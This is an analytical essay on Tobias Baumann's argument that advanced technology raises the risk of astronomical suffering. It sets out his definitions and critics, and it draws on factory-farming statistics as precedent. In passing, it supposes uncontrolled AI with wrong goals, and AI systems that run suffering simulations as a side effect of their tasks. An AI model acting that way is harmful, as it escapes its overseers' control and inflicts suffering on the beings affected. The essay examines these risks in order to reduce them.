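# Advanced technology as a risk factor for astronomical suffering

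## What Baumann claims about technology and suffering

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann holds that certain conditions make s-risks more likely or more severe. The first he lists is advanced technological capabilities, meaning a civilisation's power to create suffering on a very large scale.

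Baumann took a master's degree in mathematics at Ulm University, worked as a quantitative trader and later researched cooperation between AI systems at University College London, according to the notes to Sentientism's podcast interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. In 2020 he and Magnus Vinding founded a research centre on s-risks (EA Forum, *Center for Reducing Suffering*). His book, *Avoiding the Worst*, followed in October 2022. He discusses technology in the opening chapter and returns to it in later chapters on risk factors and emerging technologies. In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann (2022) announced the book and addressed it mainly to longtermist effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and give great weight to the far future. The book starts from the premise that suffering matters equally whoever feels it and whenever it happens. Readers who care much less about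 animals or machines than about people will find his examples less worrying, since most of the victims in them are not human.

### What counts as an s-risk

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives two definitions of an s-risk. The newer one, from an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, covers events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where an amount is significant if it is large relative to expected future suffering. The older one requires suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth. An event can meet one definition but not the other. For someone who already expects a galaxy full of misery, the newer definition covers only events that add noticeably to it, while the older one covers almost any source of misery on a galactic scale.

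The book keeps the comparison with Earth's past and adds a word. S-risks there involve "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", in the passage that Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes from it. (Simon Knutsson is a philosopher at Stockholm University and is also affiliated with Baumann's centre.)

S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as threats to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering. Conversely, a technologically successful civilisation could flourish by its own standards while running "suffering subroutines", useful computations similar enough to the brain processes behind pain that they involve suffering. Baumann classes that outcome as an s-risk but, on one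 reading of "potential", not as an existential risk. He classes uncontrolled AI as both.

How might such a thing come about? Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by their cause:

- In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of some other aim. An AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, and the simulated minds might suffer.
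- In an agential s-risk, somebody wants the harm. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology is the plainest case.
- In a natural s-risk, no agent is involved. Wild animals might be starving and falling ill on a great many planets.

Baumann classifies s-risks by their cause, regardless of what the suffering is like. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, the animals' misery would be incidental, even though it would feel the same to them whatever its cause. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. His claim about technology also applies least to these risks, because human capabilities don't cause suffering that arises without any agent, though a capable civilisation might be able to relieve it. In practice, the claim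 is about incidental and agential s-risks.

### Risk factors in place of scenarios

In the 2022 revision of his essay on risk factors, Baumann compares them to a poor diet, which is not a disease but raises the risk of many. A doctor can sensibly warn against it without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get. The 2019 original, still available on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog as *Risk factors for s-risks*, used an example from disaster prevention instead. Poor governance does not cause any specific disaster, but it can hamper the response to one and so increase the damage. In both versions, a risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe, its severity, or both, but is not itself a catastrophe.

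Baumann prefers to discuss risk factors because they let him address dangers that nobody has yet imagined, and because he distrusts detailed stories about the far future, including his own. In the typology, he points out that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and that his examples together might be only a small fraction of all s-risks. A vivid scenario also tends to draw attention away from other possibilities, because people assume the example that comes to mind most easily is typical. In the Sentientism interview, he concedes that any specific example may seem speculative or even absurd to some listeners.

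The medical comparison somewhat obscures a weakness in this approach. Doctors know that diet matters because they can compare many patients who eat well with many who eat badly, but nobody can compare a sample of civilisations with and without advanced technology. Baumann accepts the general point, writing in the typology that the field lacks clear feedback loops and that a conventional evidence-based approach does not straightforwardly apply. The analogy explains what a risk factor is, but it is not evidence for his claim about technology.

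### The claim itself

In the 2019 Center on Long-Term Risk version, Baumann wrote that the simplest risk factor is humanity's capacity to create astronomical amounts of suffering "in the first place", which arguably requires advanced technology. On this view, cruelty and indifference can do terrible damage without such technology, but the total suffering is limited, and technology raises that limit.

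Baumann wrote in 2019 that advanced technology and space colonisation (the large-scale settlement of many planets or galaxies, not exploration or small outposts) raise the stakes but also have significant potential upsides. He does not say that technology makes a catastrophe inevitable or that it is bad on balance. In an earlier introductory essay, Baumann (2017) called technology neutral in itself and mentioned cultured meat as an invention that could make conventional animal farming obsolete. He admits in a footnote to that essay that advanced technology makes everything easier, so its power is not evidence of any particular outcome without a motive. He refers to the "giant cheesecake fallacy", the mistake of arguing that because a powerful agent could build giant cheesecakes, it will. This is a real limit on his claim, and he deserves credit for stating it himself.

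The technologies that matter most to Baumann are space colonisation and artificial sentience, because both would multiply sentient beings. Space colonisation would do so by giving them more places to live, assuming that the universe is currently empty, and artificial sentience by making minds easy to produce. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, Baumann argues that creating such minds in large numbers could be very cheap and profitable, for instance if experimenting on them turned out to be the most reliable way to get results in some sciences. Baumann says in the FAQ that several popular theories of consciousness allow for digital minds in principle, but that the debate is not settled. His case does not depend entirely on whether they are possible, since spreading wild animals to other planets would require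 no artificial sentience.

Knutsson gives the clearest argument for why numbers matter so much. If the number of individuals were fixed, their lives could still be horrible, and perhaps very long, but there would be fewer instances of severe misery than in a world that could keep adding individuals. Knutsson therefore treats the ability to create individuals in vast numbers as a basic risk factor in its own right.

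Part of the claim is nearly true by definition. If an s-risk must involve far more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history, a civilisation that can neither create nor reach many more beings than Earth has held will have great trouble causing one. The claim has two other parts that could turn out to be false: that humanity will acquire this capacity, and that having it would raise expected suffering even after counting the suffering the same technology could prevent. On the first, Baumann argued in 2017 that, barring a globally destabilising event, there is no reason to expect technological progress to stop soon, so space colonisation will probably become feasible at some point. He added that whether many people will want it is another question.

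### How the list changed between 2019 and 2022

In the Center on Long-Term Risk version, Baumann lists three risk factors besides advanced technology. He suspects that the factors do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

One risk factor Baumann identifies is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. People may not see them coming, may see them but be unable to slow down because competitors would overtake them, or may not care, especially if the victims are animals or machines.

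Another risk factor is inadequate security and law enforcement. Some actors want to harm others, and institutions may be unable to stop them. People usually worry about increasingly powerful weapons, but Baumann thinks strong defences may be the bigger s-risk. If nobody can invade an actor's territory, nobody can deter that actor from running a torture chamber inside it. The distances between galaxies might protect every faction in a spacefaring civilisation in this way.

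The remaining factor is polarisation, meaning that values diverge so far that factions ignore one another's moral concerns. They would then fail to make even small concessions that could prevent a great deal of suffering, and their conflicts could escalate. Widely differing values also make it more likely that someone holds very bad ones.

The 2022 revision, which matches chapter 7 of the book, rearranges the risk factors. Baumann joins advanced technology and space colonisation under one heading, moves security under conflict, and adds malevolent actors as a separate factor. Malevolence here means traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in powerful people, which he and Althaus wrote about in 2020. The new technology heading mostly changes the emphasis, because space colonisation was already his main example in 2019.

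Baumann also dropped an image he had borrowed from Bostrom in 2019, which likens developing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The black balls represent inventions that would make mass destruction, or even human extinction, far easier. Baumann suggested that the urn might also hold inventions that make it far easier to create a lot of suffering, or that give agents new reasons to do so. His example was the ability to run simulations detailed enough to contain digital minds.

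The urn image fits extinction better than suffering, as a footnote to the 2019 text explains. One bad draw at the wrong moment could end humanity, so the order of the draws matters a great deal for extinction. An s-risk depends mainly on what a civilisation does after it reaches technological maturity, the state in which it has developed nearly every possible technology. By then the balls have all been drawn, including the black ones, and what matters is how people use them. This may be why the revision drops the urn. The claim is better without it, because the image of an unlucky draw suggests that the danger lies in particular inventions arriving at particular times.

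### Two objections to the definition

Mat Rozas, a scholar at the University of Santiago de Compostela, praised the book but objected to the definition it is based on. Baumann appears not to have replied in print.

Rozas argues that the threshold is too restrictive. A sore finger tomorrow is clearly not an s-risk and galaxy-wide suffering clearly is, but it is hard to say where the line between them falls. Baumann's threshold also excludes the rise of industrial animal farming. He confirms this in a footnote to the typology, where he writes that an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Rozas would rather define s-risks as possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering". One advantage of this definition is that people who distrust arguments from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes could then work on smaller, more likely harms.

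But "substantial" is no easier to define than "astronomical", and Rozas's broader definition would weaken Baumann's claim about technology. Humanity can already cause substantial suffering, so advanced technology would increase an existing danger, whereas under Baumann's narrower definition it is close to being a precondition for the danger.

Rozas's other objection is about how total suffering is counted. If humanity settled the universe and everyone in it led a wonderful life apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation lasting some minutes, the total suffering across enough people would be astronomical, so this happy future would count as a very serious s-risk. The objection succeeds against the FAQ's wording, which refers only to suffering, but not against the sentence Knutsson quotes from the book, because a mild sensation is not severe suffering. The Foundational Research Institute's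 *S-risks* (2017), the text of an early talk on the subject, already included this qualification, describing s-risks as risks of severe suffering in the far future.

A harder case is a civilisation with a trillion times Earth's present population, in which only one in a million inhabitants suffers severely and the rest live splendidly. The number of severe sufferers would still be a million times Earth's present population. Knutsson accepts that this outcome would count as an s-risk, as mixed outcomes generally do if they contain vast severe suffering. Many people would hesitate to call such a world a disaster. Rozas mentions alternatives to counting totals, such as looking at average well-being or the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but grants that these also have unpalatable implications.

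## The theoretical case: how technology combines with other risk factors

In Baumann's account, technology hurts nobody by itself. The danger depends on who holds it and whether anyone can stop them. His 2017 introduction and his 2019 essay together supply an argument with three premises:

1. Advanced technology raises the upper limit on how much suffering a civilisation can cause.
2. Some of those who hold it may be indifferent to suffering, or may want to inflict it.
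3. Attempts to foresee the harm and prevent it may fail.

If all three are true, the technology raises expected suffering (the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability) unless it prevents more suffering than it makes possible. Baumann (2017) calls his assumptions plausible but not certain, and thinks a non-negligible probability is enough to justify concern.

The premise about the upper limit is the strongest. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann says that expansion through the universe might multiply everything by a million or a billion. Existing forms of suffering would then be an s-risk even if nobody invented a new one. To keep the total constant, a civilisation a billion times larger would have to make severe suffering a billion times rarer per head. Althaus and Gloor similarly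 argue in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that suffering would multiply even if nothing went badly wrong and things merely failed to go "right enough".

The multiplication doesn't strictly require other planets. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people could copy conscious AI systems and run them at high speed. It is also unclear how many subjects of experience a single system would contain, so the number of victims might differ from the number of machines.

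Intelligent agents can still be indifferent to suffering. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, observes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that many brilliant people eat meat while knowing how it harms animals, and that a superintelligence might be no different. Ignorance could have the same effect as indifference, because artificial minds would probably be alien to us and nobody has a reliable test for sentience in systems very unlike brains. Baumann grants, however, that even weak benevolence might prevent much of this suffering.

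He weakens the premise about prevention himself, since he thinks people could avert most s-risks if they wanted to badly enough. Technology is then dangerous mainly where people lack the will, foresight or coordination to do so. Foresight matters because it may sometimes be too late to act once the suffering has begun.

### What technology does to the other factors

Technology increases the harm that neglect can cause, and competition over technology makes such neglect more likely. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) uses Nick Bostrom and colleagues' phrase "racing to the precipice" to describe developers who skimp on precautions to avoid falling behind. Tomasik writes in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* that developers in a hurry are less likely to build in safeguards against outcomes such as scientific simulations that contain sentient beings.

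In a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk version, however, Baumann says that greater compassion may increase agential s-risks, in which an agent causes suffering deliberately. He doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is extortion, since a threat to create suffering only works on someone who cares about that suffering.

Baumann worries that conflict could become more likely if technology strongly favours either attack or defence. He shares the usual concern that strong offence makes a first strike safe, but he also fears that strong defence could produce actors whom nobody can attack and therefore nobody can deter. This second worry conflicts with a long-standing hope that better defences would bring peace. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare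 to make aggression impractical. Baumann thinks the advantage has shifted between attack and defence several times: Stone Age raiders could ambush a neighbouring tribe, medieval armies had to besiege a castle, and modern weapons presumably favour the attacker again. He calls these vague impressions.

Whether strong defence is the worse case depends on who the victims are. It protects people from foreign armies and makes escalating a war less attractive, but it does nothing for prisoners, animals or simulated minds held by the defender. Baumann's ranking makes sense if most future victims are beings created by whoever controls the territory. It also assumes that outsiders would intervene if they could, though no state has ever gone to war over another's treatment of its farm animals. He is appropriately cautious, writing only that strong defence "may even be a bigger concern".

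Advanced technology would let malevolent rulers control more people for longer. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, notes that past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, and that a stable global dictatorship may become possible. Reducing one risk factor can worsen another. Baumann worries that unreliable surveillance might leave societies unable to stop rogue actors. Better surveillance would help police catch a sadist with a powerful computer, but it would also strengthen a malevolent ruler who controlled the police.

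### Is the combined risk more than the sum?

In 2019 Baumann guessed that a world with all four of his factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. He reasoned that a society can often make up for one weakness with strengths elsewhere, but not when all the weaknesses coincide. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, those few may win protections for the victims that require little sacrifice from others. If values are bitterly polarised, a few enforced rules against deliberate harm may still prevent the worst outcomes.

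In a simple example with hypothetical numbers, advanced technology raises the possible scale of a catastrophe from 1 to 100, and neglect raises its probability from 1% to 10%.

| | Scale | Probability | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Technology only | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Neglect only | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Both | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Technology alone adds 0.99 to the starting figure and neglect alone adds 0.09, for a sum of 1.08. Together they add 9.99, about nine times as much, because one factor affects the size of the suffering, the other affects its probability, and expected value is the product of the two. If "bad" means expected suffering, the 2019 guess is reasonable.

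The 2022 revision instead claims that two factors more than double the *likelihood* of an s-risk. This doesn't hold in the toy case, where technology changes only the scale and the probability is 10% with neglect alone or with both factors.

The 2022 wording therefore needs a further assumption, which can come from the definition of an s-risk. Suppose a catastrophe must have a minimum size of 50 to count as an s-risk, and only advanced technology can cause one that large. The probability of an s-risk is then zero with neither factor or with neglect alone, 1% with technology alone and 10% with both. Together, the factors raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects, but only because of where the threshold lies. This extra increase disappears if the threshold is low enough for present-day technology to reach.

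A probability also cannot exceed 100%, so if one factor already made an s-risk 60% likely, no second factor could double that. Baumann wrote in 2017 that s-risks are "disjunctive", meaning they can come about in many unrelated ways, and factors that act in unrelated ways don't multiply each other's effects. If neglect and malevolence each created a separate path to catastrophe, with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%, slightly less than double the chance from either factor alone.

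Risk factors multiply when they remove successive safeguards on the same path. If two independent safeguards each stop nine disasters in ten, one disaster in a hundred gets through. Removing one safeguard lets through one in ten, and removing both lets through all of them. Baumann's examples of compensation are mostly of this kind. His guess is therefore most convincing for technology, which nearly every path to an s-risk requires, and less convincing for pairs such as neglect and malevolence.

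### Motive, nature and maturity

Baumann's concession that capability proves nothing without motive (the "giant cheesecake fallacy") matters most for space colonisation, the technology most central to his argument. On the podcast he is fairly sceptical that anyone will want it. He says that Mars is a barren wasteland with no atmosphere, and that people who fear a disaster on Earth could build a bunker in Antarctica. He is unsure whether large-scale colonisation will happen, but gives it attention because the stakes would be so large.

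One reply is that with enough independent actors, even a rare motive will turn up. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 article on space colonisation and suffering that among so many future beings, "someone somewhere" would simulate billions of minds in agony. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) quotes the passage in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* and objects that Torres ignores the upside of such simulations. He also doubts that someone would hold every possible set of values. He argues that an AI built to make spaceships would easily defeat one built to make paperclips, so values that spread well would crowd out the rest. He may be right about that, but it offers little reassurance about suffering, because values that spread well are not obviously more likely to be kind.

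Ćirković also raises suffering that does not depend on human technology. If humanity stays on Earth and dies out, he writes, wild animals will go on suffering here and on countless other habitable planets, and only an advanced civilisation could do anything about it. How much this counts against Baumann depends on whether those planets have animals. Baumann's worry about colonisation assumes that the universe is empty, so settlers would bring all the victims with them and find none to rescue. Nobody knows whether it is empty, but if many planets already have wild animals, settlers would add proportionally less suffering and could relieve more, which would make the claim about technology a good deal weaker.

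Baumann's point that s-risks depend mainly on what happens after technological maturity raises a more awkward objection. If every civilisation that survives reaches maturity, every long future has advanced technology as a risk factor. Doctors can use smoking to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones because some patients don't smoke, but a factor common to all long futures would not help anyone predict which of them will contain astronomical suffering. That prediction would have to rest on differences in values, institutions and conflicts.

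Baumann could answer that advanced technology still separates long futures from those in which civilisation stalls, collapses or dies out. This is true, but then extinction is one of the main ways to avoid the risk factor. Althaus and Gloor come close to accepting this when they compare preventing extinction to "buying lottery tickets over the distribution of possible futures". Preventing extinction makes a large future more likely without reliably making it better.

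Baumann gives a better answer in a footnote to the 2019 essay, writing that even if a single power eventually controls everything, the many agents who came before will have shaped it. If so, the path to maturity matters as well as the end state, and so does when a technology arrives. The danger would then come less from having advanced technology, which every surviving civilisation may have, than from getting it before having decent values and institutions.

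### War in space, or the wrong values

Torres is more pessimistic about space than Baumann, and for different reasons. John Danaher reconstructs Torres's argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that without a strong government, competition, fear and the pursuit of a fearsome reputation trap people in war. Torres thinks that peace in space would require an interstellar government, which nobody could build. Torres expects that colonists would evolve into separate species with different emotions, that the distances would rule out common institutions, and that the weapons would be too destructive for deterrence to work. Torres therefore wants humanity to put off colonisation, and argues that "the longer the delay, the better".

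Ćirković objects on physical grounds that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare. He also points out that signals cross the Solar System in minutes or hours and would reach nearby stars in years or decades, about as long as messages took in ancient empires. Only colonies spread across a galaxy or beyond would be as cut off as Torres imagines. Ćirković also suggests that beings who were no longer biological would no longer be aggressive, but this is less persuasive, since he grants that their goals and ideologies could still diverge.

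Torres expects the vast distances in space to cause wars. Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light years away are doing. This is a good reply to Torres, but that indifference is close to what worries Baumann, who fears that distance will allow cruelty to continue because neighbours who don't care about it won't stop it.

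Torres and Baumann also fear somewhat different outcomes. Torres (2018) concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that colonisation could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A war that quickly killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. The longer article describes lasting misery, with civilisations that "wallow in perpetual anxiety" when they aren't fighting, though it is debatable whether such anxiety is severe enough to count as an s-risk. Baumann also worries about escalating conflict, but his claim about technology doesn't depend on galaxy-destroying weapons.

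In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran call the underlying issue "not primarily technical but one of values". They divide the ways AI could cause large-scale suffering into human misuse, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that is faithful to flawed human values. They stress the last, because an AI that did exactly what present-day societies want might expand factory farming and make their moral blind spots permanent.

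In terms of the toy case, Leighton and Veldran want to lower the probability and say little about the scale. Baumann would largely agree with them. He wrote in 2021 that the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. But values alone don't explain the size of the danger. Leighton and Veldran list unemployment and addictive products alongside the creation of digital suffering. Bad values could produce all three, but only digital suffering has much chance of reaching the scale of an s-risk, and creating it requires technology that may not exist yet.

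### Slowing or reordering technology

Baumann lists technology first among the risk factors, but he does not campaign for less of it. In 2017 he wrote that trying to stop technological progress would just lead to zero-sum fights with people who want its benefits, and in 2021 he left the idea off his list of interventions because of the likely backlash. His own theory supports this position, because a small movement that tried to halt technology against everyone else's wishes would probably fail, and in failing it would add to conflict and polarisation, which he also lists as risk factors. He counts severe conflict involving altruistic movements as a possible source of s-risks.

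Baumann rejects unilateral action, but he says in a footnote that slower progress could conceivably be part of a political compromise. The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI, such as the one made in November by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would fit that exception if governments and rival developers agreed to them. They hardly weaken Baumann's premise that the capability will arrive eventually, because pacing a technology only delays it.

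Metzinger has proposed a narrower halt, a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in machines. This would stop one of the two technologies that worry Baumann most and leave other technologies alone, so it should face less opposition than a general halt. But it may not be enforceable. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* describes the same competitive pressures that lead developers to cut corners, and concedes that nobody can guarantee possibly conscious systems will not arise.

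According to Rozas's summary of Baumann's book, the consequences could be catastrophic if technology develops faster than ethical concern. Since nobody can realistically halt technology, Baumann advises trying to keep it from developing faster than that concern, partly through work on AI safety. This also answers the maturity objection, because even if every surviving civilisation ends up with the same technologies, people can still influence how much concern for animals and digital minds exists when those technologies arrive.

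Baumann has also considered spreading future capabilities so widely that no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he admits that it is hard to see how anyone would do this. The plan only works if each actor's share is too small to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, adding more actors raises the chance that one of them is cruel. Rules for space are a more concrete project. Baumann calls space a free-for-all at present, and governments could agree on a framework before anyone has a colony to defend.

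## The historical evidence: factory farming and other precedents

Baumann supports his claim about the future with evidence from the past, mainly factory farming. In 2017 he wrote that factory farms exist because they are profitable and technically feasible, and that most people who eat meat don't approve of animal suffering as such, but want tasty food that is produced in a way that causes it. He concluded that technological capacity plus indifference is "already enough to cause unimaginable amounts of suffering". If he is right, the objection that capability proves nothing without a motive is somewhat weaker, because the desire for tasty food is an ordinary and almost universal motive.

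### How factory farming works

Industrial farms combine several methods that depend on one another. Breeders select chickens for fast growth, which makes many of them lame, according to Browning and Veit's *Longtermism and Animals* (2025). Most chickens raised for meat live in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each. The crowding makes them aggressive, so workers trim their beaks with hot blades. Farmers often keep breeding sows in stalls too small to turn around in, although sows have a strong drive to build nests.

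Farmers also feed animals antibiotics to reduce losses, as van der Laan, Breeman and Scherer (2024) note in *Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries*. A modern sow bears 25 to 30 piglets a year, and each can gain nearly a kilogram a day. Feed no longer has to come from nearby land, and the EU imports four-fifths of the protein-rich feed its livestock need. Most farm animals die after a few weeks or months, at 2% to 20% of their normal lifespan. Browning and Veit add that subsidies support intensive farming, and that the farms don't pay for the harm they do to public health, the environment and the animals.

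All of this can happen without anyone wanting an animal to suffer, because each method makes meat cheaper and a farmer who gave them all up would struggle to compete on price.

### How much of the growth is due to technology

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to put the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, most of them chickens. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The FAO's total leaves out some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry, as Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* points out.

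Some of the increase since 1961 is due simply to there being more people. Rounded figures from Our World in Data (2025) make it possible to separate the two causes for chickens:

| | 1961 | Now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens killed per person per year | 2 | 9 | 4.5 times |
| World population | 3 billion | 8 billion | 2.7 times |
| Chickens killed per year | 6 billion | 72 billion | 12 times |

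Both the human population and the number of chickens killed per person have grown since 1961, the second by more. At the 1961 rate per person, today's eight billion people would kill 16 billion chickens a year. At today's rate, the 1961 population of three billion would kill 27 billion. The actual figure is far higher than either because the two increases multiply.

Technology accounts for only part of the growth in meat consumption per person. Our World in Data points to rising incomes, since richer countries tend to eat more meat. But income alone doesn't explain why poultry grew so much more than beef. Victoria Heath, reporting on FAO figures in the magazine *Geographical*, writes that the supply of poultry rose from under 3 kilograms per person in 1961 to 17 in 2022, while beef stayed at about 9. Industrial methods are an important part of the explanation, because chickens suit them far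 better than cattle do and chicken's low price depends on them. Van der Laan and colleagues also mention that poultry is low in fat and meets few religious objections.

The switch to chicken increased the number of animals killed because one bird yields so little meat. In the 19 countries that van der Laan and colleagues studied, the number of animals killed grew 1.7 times as fast as meat consumption between 1961 and 2020. The number of poultry killed rose from about 5 billion to 50 billion, pigs from 187 million to 738 million, and cattle and other bovines from 79 million to 130 million. Within each species, farmers needed fewer animals per kilogram of meat, but the move to smaller animals outweighed that reduction.

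People who think a chicken matters less than a cow can discount these numbers. Van der Laan and colleagues weight animals by neuron count or brain mass, counting a human as 1 and a pig as 0.027. Their weighted total grows more slowly, though poultry still dominates it. Browning and Veit find neuron-based weights unconvincing.

Counting deaths also exaggerates the growth somewhat, because suffering depends on how long animals live as well as how many die. *Zoonoses, One Health and complexity* gives about four billion chickens alive in 1961, and *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* gives 32.2 billion in 2024, both from FAO data. The number of living chickens therefore rose eightfold, while deaths rose twelvefold. The eightfold increase better reflects the growth in the total time chickens spend on farms.

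The FAO records farmed fish by weight, so their number has to be estimated separately. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) divided the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter. They estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times as many as in 1990. The range is wide because slaughter weights are uncertain and some countries report fish only in vague groups. Even the low end is close to the number of land animals killed, and the estimate excludes fish that die before slaughter.

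### Industrial warfare

Baumann's other precedent is industrial warfare, which brought chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and total war. He acknowledges the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that military deaths have fallen relative to population. This weakens the precedent but doesn't refute it, because s-risks are defined by total suffering, and total deaths can rise while the rate falls.

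Factory farming is also a better precedent than war for Baumann's theory because farmed animals can't retaliate, and neither could most of the future victims he has in mind. The threat of retaliation is one likely reason that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands.

### Technology as a remedy

Technology has also relieved a great deal of suffering. Before surgeons adopted ether in the 1840s, most patients were awake and in agony during operations. Anaesthesia is now routine for people in much of the world. Farm animals have benefited much less. Van der Laan and colleagues list mutilation without anaesthesia among the industry's common practices, although the drugs have existed for well over a century.

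Stunning before slaughter shows the same gap between inventing a remedy and using it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk version of his essay, Baumann uses better stunning as an example of how technology can make incidental suffering easier to avoid. Mood and colleagues found published settings for automated stunning machines for species that make up 20% to 24% of farmed fish. Yet less than 1% of farmed fish have any fish-specific legal protection at slaughter, and most suffocate in air or ice slurry without being stunned.

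Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, could avoid this problem because even people who don't care about animals would buy it if it were cheaper than conventional meat and just as good. Singapore approved its sale in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but it has not yet visibly reduced global slaughter, which rose again in 2024. Florida and Alabama banned it that year, which shows that a remedy can meet political resistance even when it doesn't depend on compassion.

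The philosopher David Pearce argues that mastering the biology of pleasure and pain could abolish suffering altogether, but could also create suffering worse than any human has known. Technology might therefore increase the intensity of each individual's suffering as well as the number of sufferers, which Baumann emphasizes. Chicken breeding is a modest precedent, since breeders who wanted faster growth produced birds whose legs often fail under them.

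### The wild-animal objection

A more troublesome objection is that human expansion may have reduced suffering overall by destroying wild animals' habitats. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which soon die of hunger, disease or predation. If their lives are mostly bad, fewer of them would mean less suffering. Baumann replies in a footnote that this effect "seems purely incidental", so it is weak evidence about future technology.

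Dismissing habitat loss's effect on wild-animal suffering as incidental is too quick, because the suffering on factory farms is incidental too. Baumann needs a reason to generalise from one side effect and ignore the other. A fairly good reason is that farms create more animals whenever demand rises, and the same mechanism could operate on other planets or in computers, whereas habitat loss can reduce suffering only where wild animals already live. If there is no life elsewhere in the universe, only the harmful side effect would extend beyond Earth.

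This supports using the factory farm as a model for the future, but it doesn't show whether technology has increased suffering so far. For birds, the increase on farms is plainly large. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* reports that Europe had 1.9 billion domestic chickens in 2009, more than its 144 most numerous wild bird species combined. But fish could change the answer, because there are so many in the wild. Browning and Veit cite an estimate of about a quadrillion vertebrates in the oceans. A 1% fall would remove ten trillion, nearly fifty times the number of land animals and farmed fish killed in a year.

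Nobody knows whether such a fall would be good or bad for the animals. Browning and Veit doubt that suffering outweighs positive experience in the wild, and point out that a mass extinction would reduce the number of species but not necessarily the number of animals. Insects might even spread as the climate warms. Vinding notes in *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products* that Tomasik advised against nearly all animal products even after taking account of reduced wild-animal suffering. That supports Baumann on farming, but technology's overall effect on animal suffering remains unknown.

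### Similar technology, different rules

If the harm depends on indifference as well as technology, rules that force people to take some care should reduce it even when the technology stays the same. One test is a 1999 EU directive that banned barren battery cages from 2012. These cages gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages, which must provide 750 square centimetres per hen, along with a nest, litter and perches. The United States had the same technology but no federal ban, so producers could keep using barren cages wherever state law allowed.

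The EU had well over 300 million laying hens before the ban and well over 300 million a decade later, when more than a third of them still lived in enriched cages. The ban made suffering less severe for a very large number of birds without noticeably reducing how many there were. This kind of prevention is a real achievement, but it is a weak safeguard against a technology whose main danger is the scale of the suffering it could cause.

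Rules can also vary within a country. *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) explains that the US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act applies to cattle, pigs, sheep and horses but excludes poultry and fish. It therefore leaves out most of the animals killed. The EU's general welfare directive covers birds and fish but excludes all invertebrates, despite evidence that some, such as crabs and octopuses, are sentient. Both laws protect animals that more closely resemble people and leave out some of the most numerous.

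Governments can adopt stronger rules and shut down a harmful industry quickly. In 2020 China banned the eating of wild land animals, and Javanaud and Poore note that this ended the farming of bamboo rats, civets and porcupines for food, although these were established industries. But the ban came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when human health was at stake, so it is poor evidence that governments would do the same for the victims' sake.

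### What the precedents can establish

In an interview with Sentientism, Baumann asks why it should seem crazy that something similar to factory farming could happen in future on a larger scale. History supports his concern. Technology and indifference have produced vast suffering without malice, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and factory farming has kept growing for six decades despite public knowledge of it.

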